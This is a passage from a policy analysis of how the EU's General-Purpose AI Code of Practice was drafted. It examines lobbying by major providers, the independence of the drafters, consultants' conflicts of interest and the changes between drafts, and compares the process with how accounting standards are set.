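Unequal resources widened the gap. Corporate Europe Observatory found that many civil society organisations had one or two people following the whole process, and short deadlines hurt them more than companies with large policy departments. The European Writers' Council complained privately to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, about a "rushed procedure". Its *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) endorsed the campaign groups' findings, but this adds little independent support because the council's officials were among the people the groups interviewed.

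Corporate Europe Observatory exists to expose corporate lobbying, so its report may be biased, but the basic facts do not depend on its views because the AI Office set out the provider workshops in its own call. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain was more forgiving. He told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Office had included civil society when the Act did not require it to, and had given the providers direct access in return.

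Reporters Without Borders, which had wanted the Code to deal with deepfakes, propaganda and false information from language models, withdrew from the drafting before it ended. Corporate Europe Observatory's report names no other organisation that left, but implies that there were some. Those that stayed were uneasy. One representative, speaking anonymously, feared that staying helped to "rubber stamp" the result but that leaving would let the minimum requirements sink lower. An organisation that disagrees with the IASB faces a somewhat different choice, because it can send a hostile letter, which the board will publish, without being listed among those who helped to draft the standard.

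### April to July 2025

Written comments on the third draft closed on 30 March. The chairs then worked out the final version in private, and the Code was not ready by the 2 May deadline.

In a message to participants quoted in LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), the AI Office said it had extended the deadline to prioritise "extended feedback cycles (as requested by all stakeholders)" and to allow four weeks for replies to a separate consultation on its guidelines. The guidelines were to settle matters such as which models count as general-purpose. Slaughter and May's *AI Act deadline missed as EU GPAI Code delayed until August*, a law firm's blog post, noted that the Office had not publicly explained the delay, and that some people thought it also wanted time to find out which large providers would sign.

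Newman (2025), in *AI model providers to see EU code of practice in July*, reported something similar for the news service MLex on 12 May. He attributed the delay to efforts to align the Code with the guidelines and to win the support of major AI companies under pressure from the US government. Euronews (2025) reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission in April to object to the Code.

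The official explanation that the extra weeks were for feedback is hard to reconcile with what happened next, because most participants had no new text to comment on. The guidelines consultation ran until 22 May, but it did not cover the Code. Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists three earlier versions of the Code, from November, December and March. There was no public fourth draft, although the German lobbying paper had predicted one.

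The providers, however, did see a later text. Several accounts describe what happened, and they differ in detail:

- In an update from about June, STM's *EU AI Act’s Code of Practice and summary of training content*, from an association of academic publishers, said the AI Office had met model providers one by one to secure their support. It had not yet disclosed key elements, the copyright measures among them.
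- Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice*, reported for MLex on 24 June that companies developing general-purpose models had received a revised and shorter draft.
- Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote on 30 June that a small number of leading American companies had been privileged with bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Nemitz is a former director at the Commission, and Oueslati works at The Future Society, a non-profit organisation. Their article is an opinion piece that urges the Commission to resist the companies.
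- Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, among them Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, wrote to the Commission in July. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, quoted their complaint that the Parliament had not been consulted on significant late changes, "while most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft".

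Bertuzzi's report is the best evidence because it is the most specific and came out before the argument over the final text. He described changes in the draft, so he had evidently seen it or spoken to someone who had. The lawmakers used the word "reportedly", so they were relying on others, quite possibly on press reports like his. It is unclear how many companies had the text. "Leading US companies" and "most providers" are different groups, and a small European developer left out of the first would also have had a grievance. All the accounts agree that the text, or part of it, reached some developers first. To disprove that, someone would have to confirm that a campaign group or publisher had a copy as early, and STM was still asking for more transparency.

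The AI Office held the closing plenary on 3 July. It had originally planned to present the finished Code there and let providers say whether they expected to use it. Nearly 1,000 people attended, but the Code had not appeared, and *AI Act* (Szczepanski, 2025) reported the next day that questions remained unanswered. A Commission spokesperson said on the day of the plenary that the Code would come within days (Reuters, *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules may apply*, 2025). By then Google, Meta, Mistral and several governments were citing the missing Code as one reason to postpone the Act.

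The Commission published the Code on 10 July, 102 days after the last open comment period ended and 23 days before the duties took effect. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (European Commission, 2025) credits the Code to 13 independent experts, "with input from over 1,000 stakeholders". Most of those stakeholders had given their last written input in March.

### How open, and how equal

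For its first eight months, the drafting of the Code was in some ways more open than accounting standard-setting. The chairs published three full drafts in four months, and anyone could read them online. The IASB usually publishes one draft of a standard. The first draft of the Code drew more written responses than IFRS 18 did. Human rights groups, novelists and academic publishers had a recognised place in the process, while the accounting boards hear mostly from companies, auditors and investors. Participants who got a speaking slot could address the drafters from home, free of charge, whereas the IASB holds public hearings only on some projects.

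Adding more comment rounds does not quite make up for the short time in each. Three quick rounds work for organisations with staff to spare and for comments on wording, but testing a proposed evaluation method by running it on a model takes weeks. The chairs might have done better with two drafts and twice the time on each, though with their legal deadline they probably could not have allowed anywhere near 120 days per draft.

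The IASB gives outsiders a smaller role between the draft and the final standard than the Code's process did, but it lets them watch the board debate each change. The Code's chairs summarised the working groups' discussions for the plenary but decided on the text of every draft in private.

The IASB also gives reviewers private access to a late draft of an accounting standard, during its editorial reviews. By then, anyone who followed the board's meetings knows what it has decided, and the reviewers are not asked to sign the standard. The developers who received the Code in June could still refuse to sign it, and the Commission badly wanted them to sign, so they read it as negotiators.

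The IASB must consider whether late changes need another round of comment, but nothing in the AI Office's call required the chairs or the Commission to do so. There was time for another round in early May, but hardly any by July. Even a two-week round on the revised text, as short as the one in November, would have given the publishers and campaign groups the same chance to object as the companies had. These groups first read the final Code with everyone else on 10 July, at least 16 days after developers had received a revised version.

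## Independence of the drafters and the reasons they gave

From April to July 2025, outsiders could not see how the chairs got from the third draft to the final Code, so they had to trust the thirteen people writing it. Accounting boards also need outsiders' trust, but they have rules about who may serve and publish reasons that critics can check. The Code's drafters worked under some rules of this kind and gave some reasons, but far fewer of each.

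### Independent of whom?

People who call a drafter independent may mean independent of the companies she regulates, of government, or of her own earlier views. Suppose a board member is helping to decide when a gym may count its membership fees as income. She is not independent of the companies if she owns shares in a gym chain, or of government if a minister can dismiss her for an unwelcome answer. If she once wrote a textbook arguing that gyms should count the whole fee as income at once, she may struggle to set that view aside, even if she has no money at stake and nobody is pressuring her.

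The main arrangements compare as follows:

| | Chairs of the Code | FASB members | IASB members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed by | AI Office | Trustees of the Financial Accounting Foundation | Trustees of the IFRS Foundation |
| Term | Until the Code was finished | Five years, renewable once | Five years, renewable once |
| Other jobs | Kept their posts | None | None, except for a few part-time members |
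| Main source of money | Public funds for running the process | Compulsory fee on listed companies | Contributions from countries and audit firms, sales and licences |
| Who oversees procedure | AI Office | The trustees, with the SEC above them | A committee of the trustees, with a board of public authorities above them |

### Independence from the companies

The AI Office appointed the chairs and vice-chairs in September 2024. According to their covering letter to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), it selected them for "expertise, experience, independence (including absence of financial interests)", and for a balance of gender and geography. The letter does not define a financial interest. Shares in Google would presumably count, but it is less clear whether a research grant, a paid lecture or a job offer for the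 following year from Google would. Such cases are plausible because university research on AI depends a good deal on company money and computing power.

The chairs kept their regular jobs. Yoshua Bengio, who led the group on technical safeguards, is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, and Alexander Peukert, who co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright, is a law professor in Frankfurt. The AI Office picked the chairs from volunteers and offered no payment, so they presumably lived on their usual salaries and wrote the Code around their other work.

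FASB members serve full-time and must cut their ties with previous employers. The rules for full-time IASB members are similar and also prohibit secondments and any right to return to an old job. A member who expects to return to an audit firm has a reason to favor that firm. The Code's chairs had jobs to return to, but mostly at universities and research institutes, which do not have to comply with the Code.

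Accounting standard-setters used part-time boards before moving to full-time ones. The FASB's predecessor, the Accounting Principles Board, had around 20 part-time members, most of whom also worked for audit firms or companies. In 1972 a review led by Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, recommended replacing it with a small full-time board, and the FASB opened the following year. The international board made the same change in 2001. The Code's chairs also served part-time, but without the old American board's most obvious conflict of interest. That arrangement is reasonable for a one-year project but would be a poor one for a permanent body.

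Board members sever their ties to industry, but both boards recruit from audit firms and companies, as well as from investors and universities, and members can return to industry when their terms end. Among the Code's chairs, Nuria Oliver, who led the first working group with Peukert, had previously worked at Microsoft Research. A past job probably threatens independence less than the prospect of a future one, because a former employer has little left to offer.

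The Code's drafting had more independent funding than the accounting boards have. The Commission ran the drafting with public money. The FASB gets most of its funding from a fee that US law has required listed companies to pay since 2002. Before that, it relied on voluntary contributions, which a dissatisfied company could stop. The IFRS Foundation still takes contributions from the large audit firms.

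### Independence from government

The trustees of the Financial Accounting Foundation, a non-profit, oversee the FASB. They appoint the board's members, manage its finances and check that it follows its procedure, but they may not tell it what a standard should contain. The IFRS trustees do the same for the IASB through their Due Process Oversight Committee, which handles complaints about procedure. Public authorities, including the European Commission and the SEC, sit on a separate Monitoring Board that approves the trustees' appointments. Officials can object to a proposed standard, but they do not appoint the people who write it.

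For the Code, the AI Office did nearly all of these jobs itself. It chose the chairs, set the timetable, ran the meetings, hired the support staff and negotiated with providers about signing. The chairs also relied on it to interpret the law. They wrote the third draft assuming that only a few models and providers would fall under the rules on systemic risk, and said that information from the AI Office seemed to confirm this. They left questions about who counted as a provider to guidelines the Office had yet to publish.

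The AI Act puts the AI Office in charge of encouraging and facilitating codes, so some dependence was unavoidable. The FASB is also partly dependent on a public authority, because the SEC reviews its budget and can overrule its standards. The code's chairs had some bargaining power that no rule gave them, because they did not need the work and a public resignation by Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers in the world, would have badly embarrassed the Commission. But that power depended on their fame and their willingness to use it, and a less famous vice-chair would have had much less.

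The gap in oversight matters most when somebody complains. Critics of the IASB can complain to the trustees' committee, but the Code's participants had no comparable body to hear complaints about the AI Office. They could complain to the Commission, which had organised the drafting, or to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions but can only recommend a remedy.

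### Independence from their own earlier views

Several chairs already held well-known opinions. Bengio had warned publicly that advanced AI could threaten humanity. Marietje Schaake, a former Member of the European Parliament who led the group on governance, published a book in 2024 about saving democracy from Silicon Valley. Markus Anderljung, one of her vice-chairs, had argued in 2023 that developers should assess the risks of their most capable models before release. His co-authors on that paper included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so it could be cited as evidence of bias either for or against AI developers.

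It would have been hard to avoid drafters with published views, because few people understand how to test large AI models and most of them have written about it. Accountants who join a standards board also have views on accounting. The risk is that drafters try to manage objections to their favourite ideas rather than learn from them. The usual protection is to make drafters vote separately and give their reasons.

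The accounting boards also benefit from turnover. Members serve five-year terms, so the board that finishes a long project is rarely the same as the one that started it, and newcomers have less invested in the original proposal. The Code was drafted within ten months, too quickly for such turnover, and the same people wrote each draft, read the criticism of it and decided how to respond. They changed the text substantially between drafts, which suggests that they were not committed to their first ideas. It is harder to tell whether argument or pressure moved them without their reasons.

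### The consultants

The drafting involved 1,000 participants, and the Commission hired three organisations under an existing framework contract to support the chairs: Wavestone, a French consultancy; Intellera, an Italian consultancy; and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank.

Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors managed relations with participants, handled external communications and collected questions for meetings. They said the contractors also reviewed or summarised written comments before these were used in the drafting. Wavestone would not say what it did, citing "a right to privacy with regard to our customers", so this account rests on unnamed sources.

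If it is correct, writing the summaries mattered far more than the other tasks. The chairs had three weeks to deal with the comments on the first draft, so they probably relied on the summaries to learn what people had argued, and even an accurate summary can leave out a good objection.

All three organisations had ties to companies that the Code would cover:

- Wavestone announced in 2023 that Microsoft had chosen it to help French companies adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. At the end of 2024, while it was already supporting the AI Office, it received a Microsoft Partner of the Year award. It also worked with Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business.
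- Intellera has belonged since April 2024 to Accenture, a much larger consultancy. In early 2025 Accenture described itself as "a key partner" to Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia, among others.
- CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Members pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year and get access to its task forces and some input into its research priorities.

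Wavestone earns money by installing Microsoft's AI, so it has reasons to want that AI to do well even if Microsoft isn't its client. Earlier press coverage had stated that Wavestone had no model providers among its clients. That may be literally true, since its clients in the Copilot work were the French companies, and Microsoft was the partner whose product they bought. The CEPS connection looks weaker, because five memberships at the top rate come to €150,000 a year, and think tanks often have members who disagree with one another.

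The EU's Financial Regulation requires the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could impair its ability to do the work impartially. The framework contract obliged contractors to prevent conflicts of interest, and the Commission asked bidders whether they had any. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the investigators that the Commission has wide discretion and that ties do not automatically amount to a conflict. He thought these ties could compromise the advice, and called the arrangement "not illegal" but possibly problematic politically. He thought it important to know whether the contractors had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked for itself. The Commission, Intellera and CEPS had not answered the investigators by the time they published.

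Demmke seems right. There is no evidence that anybody slanted a summary, but outsiders have no way to check, because they cannot see the comments behind the summaries.

Accounting boards run a similar risk. Both boards temporarily employ fellows from the large audit firms, and these fellows help write the staff papers that summarise comment letters. A fellow has a more direct stake in an accounting standard than Wavestone had in the Code. But the boards publish the letters, and the IASB normally publishes the staff papers too, so a respondent who feels misrepresented can prove it before the board decides.

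### The complaint to the Ombudsman

On 4 June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups accused Wavestone and Intellera of having a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI. The groups argued that the Commission should reject a contract in such a case. They also said that the Commission had not responded to them, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The Commission published the Code five weeks after the complaint.

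The complaint drew on a precedent that was only partly favourable. In 2020 Anjinho's predecessor as Ombudsman examined the Commission's decision to give BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, a contract for a study on sustainability in banking rules. Agence Europe's *Commission should have been more vigilant in the BlackRock case* reported that she thought the Commission should have asked about BlackRock's motivation, its pricing and whether its safeguards were good enough, but did not find maladministration. She considered the legal definition of a conflict of interest too vague, and the guidance too weak for officials to recognise conflicts outside a very narrow range.

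The problem arose again in 2023, when a Member of the European Parliament and another complainant objected to a contract for a study connected with competition policy. The Commission defended the award by citing measures it had taken against conflicts of interest. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into how the Commission had assessed the risk of such conflicts.

The outcome of the complaint about the Code is unclear. It is not among the key cases in the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). According to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, Anjinho mentioned three ongoing inquiries involving AI when she presented that report to the Parliament, and none of them concerned the consultants. Her office may never have opened an inquiry, even if the complaint was reasonable, since in 2025 it received 1,241 complaints within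 its mandate and opened 480 complaint-based inquiries.

Anjinho opened a separate inquiry into how European standards bodies are developing the harmonised standards for AI. The complainant objected that the bodies need not disclose who works on the standards and do not publish minutes of their meetings. Harmonised standards are supposed to replace codes of practice eventually. If the complainant is right, the Code's successor could have less visible authors than the Code, whose thirteen drafters signed their names.

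### What the chairs explained

The third draft is the best source for the chairs' reasons because its covering letter and drafting plan are fairly long. In the letter, the chairs reported how many responses each round received, including 336 for the second draft, but did not break them down by sender or argument. They thanked participants for feedback that had led to "substantial changes" and described their own work as streamlining the structure, clarifying, simplifying and adding essential details.

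The drafting plan has more substance than the letter. It sets out seven principles, such as keeping measures proportionate to the risk, asking less of small companies and leaving room for the technology to change. One of them includes an argument that a reader could dispute, which most of the letter lacks. The chairs wanted providers to be able to use other methods if these were at least as safe and less burdensome, because the best ways of managing AI risk are still unsettled.

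Key performance indicators are measurable signs of whether a company has kept a commitment, and Article 56 of the AI Act says a code should include them where appropriate. Oliver and colleagues dropped them with only a two-sentence explanation. They wrote that the draft had sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and that participants should not expect indicators in the final version.

There were defensible reasons for dropping the indicators. Counting the tests run per model, for example, rewards a provider for running many easy tests, and elsewhere in the plan the chairs warned against unnecessary proxy metrics. But they did not connect that warning to the decision, and they did not say who had argued for keeping the indicators or why they rejected those arguments. Under the IASB's procedure, the basis for conclusions would have contained a response to those arguments. Supporters of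 measurable commitments could then have challenged the reasoning, or perhaps accepted it.

The chairs explained less as the text became final. In March they wrote that they would need more time for consultation and deliberation, "both externally and internally", and that the draft still lacked the clarity they expected of the finished Code. The final safety and security chapter opens with recitals, which set out principles such as proportionality and precaution. The recitals help readers interpret the measures, but do not explain why the chairs changed the measures after March or whose objections they rejected.

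Nor do the drafts show where the chairs disagreed. The letter of March 2025 carries all thirteen names and mentions no differences among them. It would be surprising if computer scientists, lawyers and a former politician had agreed on everything. The working groups divided up the subjects, so a copyright lawyer may have had little to do with the measures on dangerous capabilities, but the signature of each chair stands behind all of it. A dissent published with an IASB standard shows an outsider that a qualified person with access to all the evidence reached the opposite conclusion. (A dissent is also a handy place to find the best arguments against a standard.)

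The Commission did not publish the comments as they came in. In December 2025 a researcher requested them, along with lists of participants and other papers, under the EU's law on access to documents. Two months later the Commission suggested cutting the request to 15 documents, although the first draft alone had drawn 354 responses. The researcher objected, and the Commission has since sent further replies with attachments. But a formal request months after publication is no substitute for a public file, because the companies have signed the code by the time anyone can compare the comments with the text.

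Publishing everything would have made some providers write less frankly about their testing and exposed the trade secrets that a few submissions must have contained. The IASB withholds sensitive passages, and the AI Office could have done the same. It could also have published the contractors' summaries with almost no extra work.

### Who approved the result

After the chairs finished, the Commission and the AI Board assessed whether the Code was adequate, about three weeks after it appeared. This was the nearest thing the Code had to an outside check, and it was a narrow one. According to the European Ombudsman, a Member of the European Parliament complained that the Code seemed to release providers, in certain circumstances, from keeping information on energy use that the Act requires. The Commission answered that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate and could not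 amend it. (The complaint led to a separate inquiry about energy data.)

The Commission could therefore only approve or reject the Code, and rejection was very unattractive because providers' duties began on 2 August. Rejecting the Code days earlier would have left companies with new legal duties and no agreed way of showing that they met them, after a year of work organised by the Commission's own AI Office. The member states on the AI Board were further removed from the drafting, but they faced the same date.

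In American accounting, by contrast, the SEC recognises the standard-setter rather than each standard. It formally recognised the FASB in 2003, so a new standard does not need an SEC vote. The SEC still follows projects closely enough that the board usually knows its opinion. An investor who wants to know why a standard should bind companies therefore has to look at the board and its procedure.

The EU's treatment of international accounting standards is the more awkward comparison, because the Commission is involved there as well as in the Code. Before a standard from the IASB becomes law in Europe, a separate advisory group, EFRAG, studies it, consults the public and publishes its advice. A committee of member states then votes, and the Parliament and the Council can object. The process often takes a year or more. The EU may leave out a part of a standard it cannot accept, which the Commission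 said it could not do with the Code.

The tests differ as well. Under EU law, the EU may adopt an accounting standard only if the standard serves the European public good and produces information that is understandable, relevant, reliable and comparable. Under Article 56, as it stood when the Commission assessed the Code, the test was whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. A code could pass that test even if outsiders could not compare one provider's safety report with another's.

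## What industry asked for and how the text changed

The final Code had fewer commitments than any of the drafts and required less of providers in several places, as the largest providers had wanted. This does not show that they caused the changes, because the drafters may have planned them anyway or the law may have required them. A good case for influence needs a documented request, a later change that matches it, and no better explanation for the change.

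Industry's requests are the hardest part to find because the European Commission promised to keep the answers to its survey on the first draft confidential. The form limited each answer on systemic risk to 500 characters, roughly 80 words, so companies with more to say unsurprisingly also wrote separate papers, some of which are public.

Companies that lobby the German government must enter their main position papers in a public register. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) lists seven papers about the AI Act that Microsoft sent to ministries between December 2024 and October 2025. Two went to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025, about four weeks after comments on the second draft closed and four weeks before the third draft appeared. The shorter of the two, *Key opportunities for improvement in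 the EU AI Act's second draft*, contains specific requests about the Code. Google's German subsidiary was also lobbying, on safety standards and on keeping the Code in line with international practice, according to its entry in the register (Lobbyregister, 2025).

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl read confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. Both groups campaign for tighter rules and chose which passages to quote. Their quotations on copyright closely match Microsoft's paper in the German register, which is some reason to trust their other quotations.

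### Five provisions in four texts

| | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final Code (July 2025) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk | A "selected" systemic risk | Optional | Off the main list, but part of a wider search for risks | Industry's way, then partly back |
| Independent external evaluation | Before deployment | Before deployment | Before release, unless the model is safe enough | Required, with two exemptions | Mostly against industry |
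| Key performance indicators | AI Office asked for suggestions | Attached to many measures | None | None | Industry's way |
| Publishing safety documents | AI Office asked providers what they would rather not publish | Public versions, with redactions | Only "where necessary" | Summaries, only if necessary | Industry's way |
| Copyright checks on third-party data | Due diligence | Due diligence, including samples | "Reasonable efforts" to get information | None | Industry's way |

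### Large-scale illegal discrimination

The first draft named six systemic risks. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *EU AI Act in Action*, they included large-scale illegal discrimination, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The chairs kept discrimination in the second draft as one of the "selected systemic risks" that every signatory would have to assess. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) gave the example of a model "transferring illegal discriminatory patterns to many downstream systems". It also created a weaker category, "additional risks for consideration", for matters such as privacy and infrastructure.

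Google and Microsoft both asked for discrimination to be moved to the weaker category. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, they used identical wording, which it took as proof that two supposed competitors had coordinated their positions. That is plausible, though a trade association could also have given both companies the sentence. Either way, the requests should not count as two companies independently reaching the same view. Only the campaign groups have reported the matching passages. Microsoft's two-page paper does not mention discrimination, so the sentence must come from another paper, perhaps the ten-page one it sent to the ministry on the same day.

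The companies had a reasonable argument for leaving some uses of their models out of the Code. If a bank uses a general-purpose model to sort loan applications and the model marks down people with foreign-sounding names, the developer may not know about that use, and the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems. In its two-page paper, Microsoft argued more generally that the Code should cover only what a provider can do to the model itself, and that other parts of the Act should cover the products built on it.

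Rights groups thought this would shift responsibility for assessment to the companies that build those products. If fifty banks use the same model, they all inherit the same fault, which the model's developer could check for once. Although the developer cannot test every use, it can test for a bias that would affect many of them.

In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to a list of risks "for potential consideration". A provider would have to deal with it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 objected that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

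Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested in a letter to Commissioner Virkkunen in late March 2025. Meyer (2025) published the letter in full in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. The members wrote that risks to fundamental rights and democracy were systemic risks that the most important providers "must assess and mitigate", and called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow the law through a code. Agence Europe counted seven signatories in *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, while Corporate Europe Observatory counted eight current and former members.

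The lawmakers had a good textual argument, because the Act's definition of systemic risk covers foreseeable harm to "fundamental rights". But the definition also requires a risk to be specific to the most capable models, and small, old models discriminate too. Whether discrimination qualifies therefore depends on which requirement one stresses. One can argue that discrimination on a very large scale is specific to the most capable models, because only they will make decisions about so many people.

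Brando Benifei, the first signatory, met AI Office staff on the day the letter went out and left optimistic. Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs, said she looked forward to further discussion but did not promise a change.

The lawmakers got part of what they wanted. The final safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of the four, but signatories must also search for other systemic risks among several broad types of harm, including "risks to fundamental rights". A provider therefore has to consider whether its model poses a systemic risk of discrimination, though it can still conclude that it does not.

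Both the companies and the lawmakers made requests that are on record, and the text changed towards what each group had asked for. If such a match counts as evidence of influence by Google and Microsoft in March, it should also count as evidence of influence by the lawmakers in July.

### Independent external evaluation

In the first draft, the chairs proposed that signatories "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", possibly by the AI Office. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out that the Act did not provide for external audits of this kind. In the second draft, the chairs made external assessment a separate commitment and proposed that each Model Report include the assessors' reports.

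Microsoft objected that providers would have to give outside evaluators enough time, engineering support and computing power, as well as "non-restrictive" access to the model. Companies were used to giving access to a few chosen assessors under strict confidentiality. Microsoft wanted the Code to recognise other methods used after release, such as outside research and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws). These methods find faults only once the public is already using the model.

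Several organisations, by contrast, argued for third-party checks. The *Position Statement* (2025) of interface, a European think tank, described mandatory assessment before deployment as "fiercely contested" and stringent third-party checks as vital. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, also used the German register. Its entry, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (Lobbyregister, 2025), demands only that the Code require testing by qualified and independent third parties.

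The third draft kept the requirement for external assessment but exempted models that "can be deemed sufficiently safe". Microsoft wrote to the ministry again in April and asked for external assessment to be voluntary, since the Act accepts either internal or external testing.

The biggest companies opposed mandatory independent evaluation and had a fair legal argument against it, but the final Code still requires it, with two exemptions. A signatory need not bring in independent evaluators if its model is similar in safety to one that has already passed, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exemption could apply widely if few organisations can do the work. Even so, the companies lost on the main point, which is evidence against the view that they dictated the Code.

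### Key performance indicators

The AI Office was keen on indicators at first. After each measure in the first draft, its survey asked, "What KPI would you add for this measure?" (KPI is the usual abbreviation for key performance indicator.)

In the second draft, the chairs attached indicators to many of the measures. One was the percentage of identified risks for which a provider had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. Another was whether the provider had kept records of the copyright assurances it obtained. The chairs called the indicators preliminary and warned readers not to treat the absence of an indicator as a final decision.

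Microsoft complained about numerical commitments, including one to spend a specific percentage of engineering hours on a task. It said this would lock in current methods of risk assessment when providers should be developing automated ones. This is a good objection, because a company that automated its safety testing would seem to be doing less of it. But in its two-page paper Microsoft asked only for the measures and indicators to be "as streamlined and outcome oriented as possible". The chairs went further, deleting every indicator from the third draft and restoring none in the final text.

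The change favored industry, but it is only loosely connected to Microsoft's request. The indicators in the second draft were rather weak. Most of those in the copyright and Safety and Security Framework chapters recorded whether a document existed, so a provider could have reached 100% with bad documents. The chairs could have replaced them with better ones, which would have given outsiders at least a few figures to compare.

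### Publishing safety documents

In the second draft, the chairs assumed that each Model Report would have a public version. A provider could remove commercially sensitive information from it if publishing that information would do harm "disproportionate to any societal benefit".

The third draft required signatories to publish information about systemic risks "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". Because the AI Office will have the full report, a provider can argue that publication is seldom necessary. Samwald and colleagues kept the condition in the final text and reduced the published documents to summaries.

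Commitments to publish information about copyright also weakened between the second and third drafts, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. In the second draft, providers had to publish the names of the crawlers they used to collect training data from websites. Writers could have used these names to check whether companies were respecting their refusal to have their work collected.

Campaigners at CAIDP, who took part in three of the working groups, told the AI Office that the third draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". They complained that it required providers to publish little more than their contact details.

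This change suited providers, but there is less evidence that they caused it. In its two-page paper, Microsoft objects to revealing trade secrets and information that others could misuse, but these objections concern technical documentation, which goes to regulators and to companies that build on the model. The paper does not include a request to keep Model Reports from the public. In its first survey, the AI Office listed 15 kinds of information, from energy consumption to testing, and asked providers which ones they would rather not be encouraged to publish. Their answers to this question would be good evidence, but they are confidential.

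### Copyright checks on third-party data

Developers buy or download much of their training data from others, and some of it contains pirated books. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter of the Code in a paper. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

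Under the second draft, a provider buying a dataset would have asked the seller for assurances that it was legal and checked whether those assurances were plausible. If the assurances were inadequate, the provider would have examined random samples of the dataset. The chairs said that nobody would have to check every work.

Microsoft asked the chairs to remove the measure, saying that it reversed the burden of proof. Normally an author who claims that a company has infringed her copyright has to prove it, but the measure would have required the company to collect evidence of its own good conduct beforehand. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council took the opposite view, saying that companies had used authors' works without asking, "and now we have to prove they used it". This is hard for authors to prove when they cannot see the training data.

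In the third draft, the chairs replaced due diligence on third-party data with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The German book trade association, the Börsenverein (2025), objected that the draft settled open legal questions against authors. It also argued that a weak code was bad for developers, who could follow it and still be sued by authors. The final copyright chapter has no measure on third-party data.

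This is the clearest match among the five. Microsoft asked the chairs to delete the measure in February, they weakened it in March, and it was gone by July. Microsoft also asked them to delete a neighbouring measure on lawful access to protected works, but a version of that one survived for content that providers collect from the web themselves.

### Other explanations

The Act's limits explain some changes better than others. Article 55 contains no duty to publish safety reports, so the chairs had little legal support for a strong commitment on publication. But the Act expressly mentions key performance indicators, and the chairs still dropped them. The Act also allows providers to test their models internally, yet the chairs required external evaluators. If the chairs had only been trimming the Code to fit the Act, they would probably have kept the indicators and dropped the requirement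 for external evaluators.

Legal review is a more plausible explanation for the change on discrimination. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office pointed out that "systemic risk" has to mean the same for companies that do not sign the Code, so the list of risks "might ultimately be better placed" in the Office's guidelines. The Office therefore had doubts about the list in December 2024, before Microsoft sent its papers in February. But those doubts applied to every risk on the list, so they do not explain why discrimination lost its place and cyberattacks did not.

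The chairs also said that they were simplifying the text, and the number of commitments did fall, from 21 in the second draft to 18 in the third and 12 in the final Code. Deleting the indicators was an obvious way to shorten the text. But simplification was also a demand from industry and a political aim of the Commission. Shortly after Meta and Google criticised the Code in February, Virkkunen promised that it would not create "any extra burden". A chair who cut a measure that month to simplify the text was doing what the companies and the Commission both wanted, and may not have known which of them had persuaded her.

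Industry groups saw improvements in the text but wanted further changes. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that twelve European digital associations called the third draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step". Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, found the final Code simpler than the early drafts and closer to the wording of the law, but still wanted less bureaucracy.

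Member states may also have asked for changes, but the European Commission's timetable lists only the dates of their meetings with the chairs, not what they said. Even if a government asked for a change, the idea could have come from industry, because Google and Microsoft were sending their papers to governments.

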